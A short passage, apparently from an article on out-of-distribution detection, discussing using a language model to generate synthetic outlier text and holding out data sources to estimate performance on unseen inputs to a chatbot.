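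For text, a developer can ask a language model to write the outliers. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* for tasks such as detecting toxic comments and classifying sentiment, and reached a false positive rate of zero on some of their nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets. This is promising when the developer knows what kinds of text to ask for. But users of a general chatbot can write about anything, so the developer can't briefly describe either the harmless or the malicious prompts. In that case, the developer can still collect text from many sources and hold out one source at a time to estimate the loss on a new source before deployment.
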